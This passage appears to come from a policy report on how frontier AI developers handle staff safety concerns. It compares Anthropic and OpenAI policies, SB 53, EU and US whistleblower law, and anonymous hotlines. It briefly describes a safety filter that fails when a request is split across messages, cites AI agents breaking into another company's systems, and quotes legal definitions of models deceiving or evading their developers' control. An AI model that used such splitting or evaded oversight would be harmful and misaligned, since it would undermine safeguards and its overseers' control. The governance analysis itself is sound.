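The Institute does not score Microsoft, but Stelling and colleagues assessed the company's safety framework and found that it mentioned a role resembling a chief risk officer without describing it in detail. That is too little information to tell what a Microsoft employee could report, or to whom.

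### Six concerns about one release

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and its safety staff have six complaints:

1. The team skipped its planned test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons.
2. It ran a test of the model's ability to do AI research for one afternoon, although earlier models had a week.
3. The filter against attacks on industrial control systems fails when a user splits a request over several messages.
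4. The safety report due out with the model calls that filter reliable.
5. One researcher accepts all the evidence but thinks the remaining risk is too high.
6. A manager told an evaluator to leave a failed run out of her write-up.

The table sorts them by the wording of the two published policies, as if each company in turn were making the release. The companies might interpret their own policies more generously.

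| Concern | At Anthropic, under the RSP policy | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | A breach if it leaves a required risk analysis without evidence on biological weapons; the RSP requires no particular test | Safety concern; Misconduct if deliberate and against policy |
| Test run too briefly | Hard to call a breach, since the RSP requires "significant effort" and sets no minimum | Safety concern, as a gap in testing |
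| Weak safeguard | Probably no breach, unless a Risk Report described this filter | Safety concern, as an insufficient safeguard |
| Misleading safety report | Arguable for a Risk Report, which Anthropic intends to be candid; doubtful for other documents | Misconduct if it breaks a law or policy; otherwise a safety concern at best |
| Disagreement over acceptable risk | No breach; the chief executive and the RSO decide | Safety concern, but the review looks at how the company decided |
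| Order to drop a finding | A breach if a required analysis then lacks evidence | Misconduct if it breaks a policy on testing; otherwise a safety concern |

Anthropic's published policy doesn't formally cover the disagreement, and it probably doesn't cover the short test or the weak filter either. The filter is the most surprising of the three, because its failure is clear and anybody could reproduce it. The RSP sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for automated research, but not for cyberattacks. A filter that let through requests about nerve agents could breach Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections, but the tester who found this filter's weakness would have to rely on some other policy.

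She may have one, because in the same 2025 survey Anthropic ticked all five kinds of concern, including safety concerns that break no specific rule. If that is right, most of the six complaints are covered at Anthropic, in documents it has not published. The researcher who disagrees can also comment when Anthropic invites internal feedback on a Risk Report, and that feedback goes to the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust. But Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so there may be no draft to comment on in the week of the launch.

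OpenAI has a channel for every complaint, but only three of the six could count as Misconduct and lead to an investigation, and whether each one does depends on someone's intentions or on the wording of a policy. The researcher who thinks the risk is too high may hear that the right people considered it. OpenAI tells staff that if a decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair for most decisions, but it also means that the review can end without anyone answering her argument about the risk.

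The misleading report fits OpenAI's policy least well. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI ticked every kind of concern except misleading communication with outsiders, and the Institute gave the company 0 out of 10 on a related item. The examples in the January 2026 policy still don't include misleading communication. They mention misleading outputs, but those are what a model produces, not what the company publishes about it. Some misleading reports will break the law, which would make them Misconduct, but staff should not have to do the legal analysis to tell which category applies.

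### One wide channel or several narrow ones

A narrow channel limits reports to questions an investigator can settle, such as whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time or disclosed its redactions. The board can then track how many of the concerns raised turned out to be right, and safety concerns don't wait in the same queue as complaints about expenses. A narrow channel also keeps arguments about risk out of disciplinary procedure. People would argue less freely if a cautious or incautious judgement could put a colleague through the same process as a fraud allegation. OpenAI has a reasonable case that staff can settle most safety questions better in ordinary discussion with those who know the context.

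OpenAI's list of Misconduct includes leaks to the media, which is another reason for separation. The Compliance team that receives safety concerns is also one of the teams that may investigate employees for talking to outsiders, so a worried employee who has already spoken to a friend at another lab might well decide not to contact the team.

The case for one wide channel is that people struggle to classify their concerns. Someone who sees a failed test may not know whether anyone meant to hide it, which version of the framework applies or whether a lawyer would call it a breach. Even AIWI, which studies these policies closely, described the relation between Anthropic's RSP policy and its unpublished ones as "a bit confusing", and a contractor with little time will not find it clearer. Separate channels also let one office decide that a report belongs to another, and a few days before launch,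 a single wrong referral may be enough to lose the report.

The wide channel is better, provided that the developer handles different kinds of concern separately after staff report them. Staff should need to know only one address, and the people who receive the reports should sort them. OpenAI is already close to this. Its Integrity Line accepts both categories, and OpenAI tells anyone unsure whether something counts as Misconduct to report it anyway. It should also investigate every suspected breach of its safety framework, whether or not the breach looks deliberate. And it should tell reporters which category their concern went into, and why, in time for them to contest it, since AIWI found no appeals process in the policy. If a concern involves danger but no breach, the developer should give a technical answer before the release date and include any remaining disagreement in the record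 of the decision.

Separate handling would also deal with the leak problem, if the people who receive safety concerns don't investigate leaks. A small developer may not have enough staff for that and could hire an outside firm to receive reports instead.

A single address will receive many messages that have nothing to do with safety, and someone has to read them all, which delays responses to the safety concerns. The intake form can reduce this delay by first asking whether the concern is about a model the company has not yet released and, if so, when the launch is due.

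## Meeting the legal minimum

A developer must accept at least the concerns that the law requires it to accept. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to a legal specification for a concern channel. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 lets employees report

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must not retaliate against certain employees for reporting, or use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting, and it must tell them their rights. A large frontier developer, whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous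 calendar year, must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all far above that revenue threshold.

SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the Act's transparency rules.

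"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

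This definition would probably not cover the tester whose filter lets through requests for help attacking industrial control systems. Such an attack could hurt far more than 50 people, but a person would carry it out with the model's help. The Act counts a model's help only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A cyberattack counts only if the model itself acts without meaningful oversight.

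SB 53's transparency rules may serve an employee better than its protection for reports of danger. A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, so breaching the framework now also breaks state law and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who reports such a breach is therefore reporting illegal conduct, which ordinary whistleblower law has always covered. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold. Their criticism is right for reports of danger, but an employee reporting a breach of the transparency rules doesn't have to meet that threshold.

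Here too, when a developer deletes a commitment from its framework, there are fewer breaches for staff to report. But the Act requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so staff can at least see what was removed.

### Who is a "covered employee"

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects only a "covered employee", whom it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are:

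- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death, injury or property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

An evaluator who tests for biological weapons and a security engineer who guards the weights both fit the definition. A product manager who learns that the team skipped the biological test probably does not, nor does an engineer on another team who happens to read the transcript. The chapter doesn't mention contractors, former staff or outside testers. The definition depends on a person's responsibilities rather than what she knows, so a company could, in theory, reduce the number of covered employees by the way it writes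 job descriptions.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects other employees who report suspected breaches of law, and SB 53 confirms that this includes breaches of its own rules. The product manager is therefore protected if she reports that the company ignored its framework. But she has no equivalent protection if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. She also has no statutory right to use the anonymous process or receive its updates.

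The Act also limits who can receive a protected report. An employee may go to the state's Attorney General (who has a hotline), a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety organisations are not on the list.

Under this wording, a compliance officer who receives reports but has no responsibility for safety risks may not count as a covered employee, and the staff of an outside hotline firm are not the developer's employees. The developer can remove the doubt by giving its intake staff formal responsibility for safety concerns and promising the same protection for any report made through the channel. It should make that promise to everyone who works for it, because deciding who is "covered" after a report arrives would seem like an excuse to deny protection.

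### What the internal process must do

A covered employee can use a large developer's anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach. Protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause", which is a stricter test, so an employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could use the process and still lack the Act's protection.

The developer must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and response. It therefore needs a way to write back to someone it cannot identify, which a one-way web form doesn't provide. Many reporters will have less than a month before a launch, so the first update may arrive after the launch. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

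The duty to share a report doesn't extend to an officer or director accused in it. This safeguard is limited because the Act doesn't specify who should investigate a chief executive, or prevent the accused from hearing about the report some other way. A designer should name a substitute recipient in advance, such as the chair of a board committee, because staff who have received a complaint about their own boss are badly placed to choose one.

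Frontier developers, including smaller ones, must notify covered employees of their rights in one of two ways. They can display a notice in their workplaces at all times and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff. Or they can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each one acknowledges it.

An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. She must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when it decides. The order stays in force during an appeal. If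 she wins, the court may award reasonable attorney's fees.

The $1 million penalty applies to the transparency rules, not to the whistleblower chapter. A large developer that neglected its monthly updates would therefore face a greater risk from employee lawsuits than from that fine. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees.

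### OpenAI's policy against SB 53

AIWI checked OpenAI's policy against the Act in January 2026. It found that OpenAI met the core requirements: an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation, and freedom to report outside the company. It also found that the policy does not explicitly commit to four duties. The table compares these duties and the anonymous process with the wording of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

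| Duty under SB 53 | What OpenAI's policy offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal process | An Integrity Line open to all personnel, with two-way messages | Meets the duty, and goes wider |
| Monthly updates | One update within 30 days for Misconduct; for safety concerns, word when the review ends | No commitment |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | Escalation of some individual concerns to senior leaders or board committees | No commitment |
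| Accused leaders left out | A check for conflicts of interest before Compliance assigns a Misconduct report | Partial |
| Notice of rights | Links to the Act and to the Attorney General's hotline | No commitment to either form of notice |

The gap on updates is wider than AIWI's assessment suggests. AIWI gives OpenAI credit for the 30-day update, but that promise doesn't cover AI Safety Concerns. A warning of catastrophic danger would normally be classed as an AI Safety Concern, and California wrote its process for that kind of warning. The Act also assumes that the company will investigate, which OpenAI doesn't formally do for safety concerns. OpenAI could argue that a review by subject experts is enough, since the Act doesn't define an investigation, but the reporter would still have a right to hear from the company every month.

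AIWI slightly overstates the notice requirement. It describes a yearly notice that the company must also display at all times, but the Act lets a developer do either one. An annual email that staff have to acknowledge would be enough.

None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the law. The Act requires the company to do these things, not to promise them in a public policy, and AIWI accepts that OpenAI may already do them. But OpenAI could add the commitments to its policy in one paragraph, which would help employees notice if, for example, a monthly update they are owed doesn't arrive.

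AIWI also sees the open access to the Integrity Line as a sign that OpenAI treats all employees as covered. That may be too generous, since a company loses little by letting everyone use a hotline, and doing so doesn't give a product manager the Act's protection in court.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) requires organisations with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. Member states apply the directive through their own laws and decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. California requires large developers to accept them.

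The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and volunteers. If a reporter shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

There are three steps of disclosure, although the order is looser than many summaries suggest:

1. **Inside the organisation.** The directive encourages staff to start here but doesn't require it.
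2. **To a competent authority.** Staff can go there at any time, whether or not they have reported internally. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
3. **To the public.** The law protects this only if the authority has failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence.

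OpenAI's appendix for the EU gets the third step wrong. It suggests that the law may protect public disclosure after a report made "internally and/or to a competent authority" has led to no appropriate action. Under Article 15 of the directive, an internal report alone is not enough to meet this condition; the reporter must also have gone to an authority. Some national laws may be more generous, but an employee who relied on the appendix could go to the press after an unanswered internal report and have no protection. The appendix also mentions the legal time limits without giving them.

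Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, it protected a person reporting such a breach only if it also broke another EU rule within the directive's scope. The directive still covers breaches rather than dangers as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so an employee can often present a serious worry about a release as a suspected breach of that duty. This would be harder for a researcher who accepts all the evidence but thinks the remaining risk is too high.

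The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches directly and anonymously in any official EU language, then exchange messages with the office. A developer's policy should link to this tool, as OpenAI's policy links to the California hotline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find (for instance on the company's website), and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. These are examples, so a signatory can leave some out. Google and Mistral signed the code, but neither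 has published its full whistleblower policy.

### US federal law

No federal statute clearly protects an employee of a private AI company who warns of a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal employees this protection. But whistleblower laws for the private sector mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the most important ones for a developer concern finance.

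The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers strong remedies, including double back pay, to people who face retaliation for reporting breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this protection covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations only to senior managers before the company dismissed him. An employee who follows company advice and raises a securities concern internally first therefore has less protection than a colleague who goes straight to the SEC. Employers who want to hear concerns first have to promise the missing protection themselves.

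The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports of suspected fraud and breaches of SEC rules, but only at companies with shares registered with the SEC and at their contractors. An employee who believed her company had misled investors about a model's safety might qualify, but one who had found a weak filter would not, unless the company had told shareholders something false about it. The act also requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up a confidential, anonymous way for staff to raise concerns about accounting and auditing.

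Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley applies to them. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when they published their whistleblowing policies. The Act would protect each company's staff once that company registered its shares, and a developer preparing to list should have the audit committee's channel ready by then. It would be sensible to use the same address for that channel and for safety concerns, but handle the two separately.

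On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to fill the wider gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no casualty threshold, as well as those who report breaches of federal law or security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. According to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could get their job back and receive double back pay if the company retaliated. Companies could not use a clause signed in advance to force them into private arbitration.

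Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in and warned a government body. SB 53 would have protected her only if she was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the harm could be catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking the transparency rules. Under the bill, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger would have been enough.

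Accounts differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among those covered, while Sayidali and colleagues describe them as added in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The bill has not become law. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by mid-November either, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If this Congress does not pass Grassley's bill, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

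### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers safety plans and incident reports, while whistleblowers fall under the state's general law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That section is broader than California's law in some respects. It protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In most cases, though, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body. A clear internal channel therefore matters even more in New York, because using it is usually how staff keep their protection.

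Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the one exception to the rule that states protect only reports of illegal acts. Illinois is now an exception too, because since January 2025 its Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. A developer with staff in Illinois should also check the state's frontier safety law for extra duties, but the Whistleblower Act applies in any case.

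Congress may override some of these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November she was reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It is unclear whether either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which is part of California's Labor Code rather than its transparency rules. A developer that dismantled its process in the hope of pre-emption would take a large legal risk to save very little money.

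### The laws compared

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Deadlines | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger; breach of the Act's transparency rules | Large developers: monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly sharing with leaders | Court orders, attorney's fees, and remedies under other laws |
| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected breaches of law | None for the employer's reply | Damages and other relief in court |
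| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law within its scope | Acknowledgement in 7 days; feedback within 3 months | Set by national law; employer must justify its action |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | None for the employer's reply | Reinstatement, double back pay |
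| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud; breaches of SEC rules | None for the employer's reply; employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department | Reinstatement, back pay with interest |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger | None for the employer's reply; employee has 2 years to sue | Reinstatement, back pay, punitive damages in some cases |
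| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger | None for the employer's reply | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not in force) | Current and former employees; accounts differ on contractors | Substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law; security weaknesses | None known for the employer's reply; employee would have 6 years to claim | Reinstatement, double back pay |

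## Taking reports by name, in confidence or anonymously

Staff who use a concern channel can usually give their name openly, in confidence or not at all. Their choice affects how quickly anyone can answer them. In a small team, reporting confidentially or anonymously may hide their identity less than they expect, because colleagues often recognise a report by its content.

### One report through a third-party hotline

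Suppose the tester who found the weak filter makes no progress on Friday and decides on Saturday to report it anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI both run their anonymous lines on outside software. Anthropic uses NAVEX, according to AIWI, and OpenAI's Integrity Line has a web address belonging to EQS Group, which sells a similar product. The steps below mostly follow NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions* about its EthicsPoint tool, but a client's version may differ.

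Someone with a concern first has to find the reporting form. Before Anthropic published its policy, one of its employees publicly described doing this. The employee knew the channel existed but had forgotten the name of the internal shortcut, so they searched the links beginning with "rsp-" and found a two-page policy that linked to the outside form. They then added more names for the shortcut so that others would find it sooner. The form was on the open internet, so staff could reach it from a personal device or after leaving the company. This is one person's account, and that person trusted Anthropic enough to say that in reality they would just post in a chat channel. A contractor in her first month would probably have had more trouble. The yearly notice of rights that SB 53 allows is an obvious place to print the form's address, which would also save people from searching for it on a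 work computer.

Someone reporting anonymously can fill in the form online or phone an interviewer, who types her answers into the same form. She leaves the space for her name blank. When she submits the report, the system gives her a random number called a report key and asks her to choose a password. If she loses either one, she has to file again and mention the earlier report. UMB, a Maryland university that uses the same tool, tells its staff that it cannot look up or reset their logins.

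NAVEX passes the report, without judging it, to particular people in the company, depending on the type of violation and where it happened. It designed the system to keep reports from anyone they implicate. At Anthropic the default recipient is the RSO, and at OpenAI the Compliance team manages the line. The case manager can post questions in the system, and the tester logs in with her key to read and answer them. The case manager learns nothing about her except what she writes. OpenAI may also invite an anonymous reporter to a meeting, which she can refuse.

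Nobody can call an anonymous reporter with an urgent question, so the developer has to wait for her to get back in touch. EthicsPoint's *Report by Phone* asks reporters to return in two to three business days. If she reports on a Saturday and the launch is on Tuesday, she would return on launch day or the day after. When a release is close, the developer should ask her to return within hours and have its questions ready by then.

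The hotline hides where the report came from, but the company has other records:

| Trace | Can the company see it? |
|---|---|
| Her internet address | Not through the hotline, since NAVEX says it keeps no such logs |
| Her visit to the hotline's website | Possibly, if she uses a work computer or network |
| The text and any attached files | Yes, including an author's name left in a file's properties |
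| Who opened the test results | Probably, from the company's own access records |

EthicsPoint's suggestion to use a computer outside work would better protect staff who fear that a work computer's log will identify them. EthicsPoint also tries to reassure them by saying that it keeps no connection logs, but the log they are worried about belongs to their employer.

OpenAI promises that it has no way to access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Its 2024 policy also prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the line anonymously. The 2026 policy drops that sentence and says only that OpenAI will respect a request for anonymity. OpenAI may have kept the rule in another document, but it should restore it to this one, because a manager could still try to identify a reporter without metadata by comparing the report with a meeting's attendance list.

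People who report in confidence also have less protection than they might assume. Outside the EU, OpenAI promises to share a reporter's information only with a limited number of people who need to know, whom it chooses. In the EU, it also promises not to reveal her identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, to anyone but authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. AIWI noticed that only the EU appendix requires this consent. Applying the requirement everywhere would be a very small burden on OpenAI.

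### Informal questions and formal reports

Many people with a worry do not want to file anything. In February 2026 Anthropic opened an informal route that lets them talk a worry over before deciding whether to report it. Only a filed report starts an investigation. The revision that added this route also lets staff report by email as well as through the outside form.

This makes it much easier to speak up. An evaluator who wonders whether one afternoon of testing counts as "significant effort" may not want to accuse colleagues of breaking the rules. She can ask instead, and somebody who knows the RSP may be able to answer within the hour, with no investigation needed if the answer satisfies her.

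The concern may also go no further than the conversation. If the person she asks says, "Leave it with me", she may think the company is now looking into it. Under Anthropic's rule it isn't, and she may find out only when the model launches. The listener might also wrongly tell her that there is no breach, and without a record nobody else would have reason to check that answer. Anthropic's board hears about reports every quarter but may well not hear about conversations.

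An informal conversation also reveals her identity. So does an email from a work account, although it creates a dated record and lets her attach a transcript. If she later reports anonymously, the person she spoke to will know who wrote the report.

The rule is reasonable, since people would stop asking questions if every question opened an investigation. But the listener should have to tell her plainly that she has not yet filed a report, send her a two-line note of the question and the answer, and file a report himself if the answer leaves a real doubt about a model due out soon.

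Anthropic lists other informal routes among its voluntary commitments: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The tester could post the filter's failure in the forum even if it doesn't breach the RSP. However, Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

### When the content identifies the writer

Hotline operators warn reporters not to identify themselves by accident. NAVEX gives the examples "From my cube next to Jan Smith" and "In my 33 years", and UMB gives "I work on the same project as Sue and Patrick". A careful reporter can leave such phrases out, but it is much harder to hide that she knows something few other people know, because that knowledge is usually the point of the report.

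Take a developer with 3,000 staff. Forty of them saw a failed test result, six of the forty attended the launch review, and two of the six objected there. How well an anonymous reporter can hide depends on how much her report reveals:

| What the report shows about its writer | People who fit | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Knows the test result | 40 | 2.5% |
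| Knows what people said at the launch review | 6 | 17% |
| Makes an objection already raised there | 2 | 50% |

Just mentioning the test result shrinks the group by a factor of 75. In the last row, the other objector can tell who wrote the report, because she knows she did not write it herself.

Managers rarely guess at random who wrote a report. Suppose a report shows only that its writer was at a review where two people objected and four kept quiet, and managers think each objector is five times as likely to have filed it as each of the others. They would then put the chance at 36% for each objector and 7% for each of the others. If one of the quiet four wrote it, suspicion still falls mainly on the two objectors, so protection against retaliation has to cover people whom managers wrongly suspect.

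The tester in the earlier example is already in the last row, because she posted her transcript in the team's chat. She did what a company like OpenAI, which prefers to settle safety concerns in ordinary discussion, would have wanted. Most people will also discuss a concern openly first, and will have lost their anonymity by the time they want it. A developer that encourages open discussion first should tell staff about this risk, so that anyone who expects trouble can start with the hotline.

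The Anthropic employee who described the form admitted that the company could do little about reports that only one person could have written, beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate. That is mostly right, but there are a few ways to make the writer harder to pick out:

- **Delay.** If the test result goes into an assessment that 200 people read, the 40 become 200 and a random guess is right 0.5% of the time. But the model may be out by then, so waiting suits complaints about past conduct better than warnings about a launch.
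- **An intermediary.** A lawyer or a trusted colleague in another team can file the report and answer questions the same day. But another person then knows her name, details get lost in the retelling, and a colleague who files for her takes on the suspicion.
- **A joint report.** If ten of the forty file together, any one of the forty is now 25% likely to be among the authors, up from 2.5%. A joint report makes each author easier to guess and protects them by making it awkward to punish ten people. Recruiting them also takes time, and anyone who declines knows about the plan.
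- **Wider access.** If 400 people can see test results, a random guess is right 0.25% of the time. Wider access also makes leaks likelier, and some results would help an attacker. It hides nobody if access records show that only forty people opened the file.

The investigator can also check several filters instead of only the one in the report, so that the engineers who run the checks cannot tell which filter the report was about, or whether there was a report. This takes testers' time in the week when they have least to spare.

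### How much detail to include

Details that make a report useful can also identify its writer, and in AI safety they can be dangerous in themselves. The tester's transcript shows how to get help with attacking industrial control systems, so uploading it to the hotline would put a working method of attack in another company's database. EQS Group's *Security* page says encryption prevents the firm from reading its clients' reports, but that is the vendor's own claim, and a developer's security rules may forbid the upload anyway. However, OpenAI warns it may be unable to investigate a report of misconduct that is too vague.

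"The cyber filter doesn't work" is too vague, and an executive with a passed test in front of him could dismiss it in a minute. She could write this instead:

> The filter for attacks on industrial control systems lets a request through if the user splits it over four or five messages. Anyone with access to the model can check this by splitting a request that the filter refuses. The assessment records the filter as passed, and the launch is on Tuesday.

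This version contains no prompts, quotes or references to internal files, and an engineer could confirm it in an hour. It also protects her identity better, because anyone who had tried the model could have found the same fault. Citing the test log would narrow the search to people who had opened it. If the case manager needs the transcript, the reporter can agree through the hotline to leave it somewhere inside the company's own systems, accepting that this may reveal who she is.

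Anonymous reporting is easiest when anyone can reproduce the finding. A researcher who accepts all the evidence but thinks the remaining risk is too high has only an argument to offer, and colleagues who have heard it before will recognise it. Removing whatever is distinctive would leave little for anyone to answer, so the researcher would do better to sign the report.

The form can have fields for the details an investigator needs: the model, the safeguard or test, what happened, how to check it, and when the launch is due. Its instructions should tell people not to paste in dangerous material, and to mention meetings or colleagues only if the concern makes no sense without them.

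### Advice from outside before reporting

Some people hesitate to report because they are not sure the problem is serious, and asking an outside expert could breach their duty of confidentiality. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched a free service for them in December 2024. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes the service as offering anonymous advice on whether a development is cause for concern.

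The process, as set out in AIWI's *Third Opinion*, resembles a hotline, except that the messages go to independent experts and the asker leaves out all confidential facts:

1. The employee submits a question through a form that works only over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. She gets a code for logging back in and has to check for replies herself, because AIWI stores no contact details.
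2. AIWI arranges an anonymous call, with the camera off and no real name, to reword the question so that it cannot be traced to her or her employer.
3. They choose experts together, and AIWI approaches them. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
4. AIWI passes on the answers and any follow-up questions. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.
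5. If she is still worried, AIWI can put her in touch with an organisation where legal privilege protects what she says.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose laboratory does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. After the call, he instead asks what should determine whether a developer publishes evaluations, when it should not, and what leading laboratories have done. The experts can answer these questions without knowing where he works, and gathering their answers takes about three weeks.

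Tom's question suits this service because it is about what is normal in the industry. The tester's suits it less well, because experts could tell her in general terms how a developer should test a filter against split requests but could not look at her transcript. Their answers could also take weeks. AIWI says it can try to go faster if time is short, but it does not guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that she will stay anonymous. A court could also order AIWI to hand over whatever it had not yet deleted.

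AIWI advises people to run a small language model on their own computer to remove their writing style from the questions they submit. This would also work for a hotline report, as long as the reporter checks that the model has kept the technical point intact.

Developers have some reason to dislike such a service, since even a reworded question can hint at what a company is doing. But without it, an employee may ask a friend at another laboratory and tell the friend everything. A developer's policy could let staff seek outside advice if they reveal nothing confidential. Better still, the developer could retain an independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement, can see the evidence, and need not tell the company who asked. A question like the tester's might then get an answer in a day.

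### How anonymous reports compare with named ones

The best figures on anonymous reporting come from firms that sell hotlines, and they cover employers of every kind rather than AI developers specifically. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, reports 56% for its own cases.

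In NAVEX's data, the median organisation found 34% of anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named reports, and the gap has been about this wide for three years. The data leave out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which probably happens more often with anonymous reports. If so, the true gap is wider.

Part of the gap comes from what people report. Across all the organisations, 40% of discrimination complaints were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 32% of all discrimination complaints, named or anonymous. For product quality and safety, the category nearest to a concern about a release, 18% of reports were anonymous and investigators confirmed 69% of all reports. People who report a faulty product mostly give their names, perhaps because they are not accusing a particular person and the product can be tested. NAVEX does not publish the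 gap in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports within that category. The figures also do not show whether investigators give up sooner on anonymous reports, and an unconfirmed report is not necessarily false.

A company that ignored anonymous reports would still miss many correct ones. Taking the medians at face value, 100 reports with enough information to investigate would include 55 anonymous and 45 named reports. About 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 of the named ones would prove correct. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the calculation suggests that a little under half of confirmed reports are anonymous.

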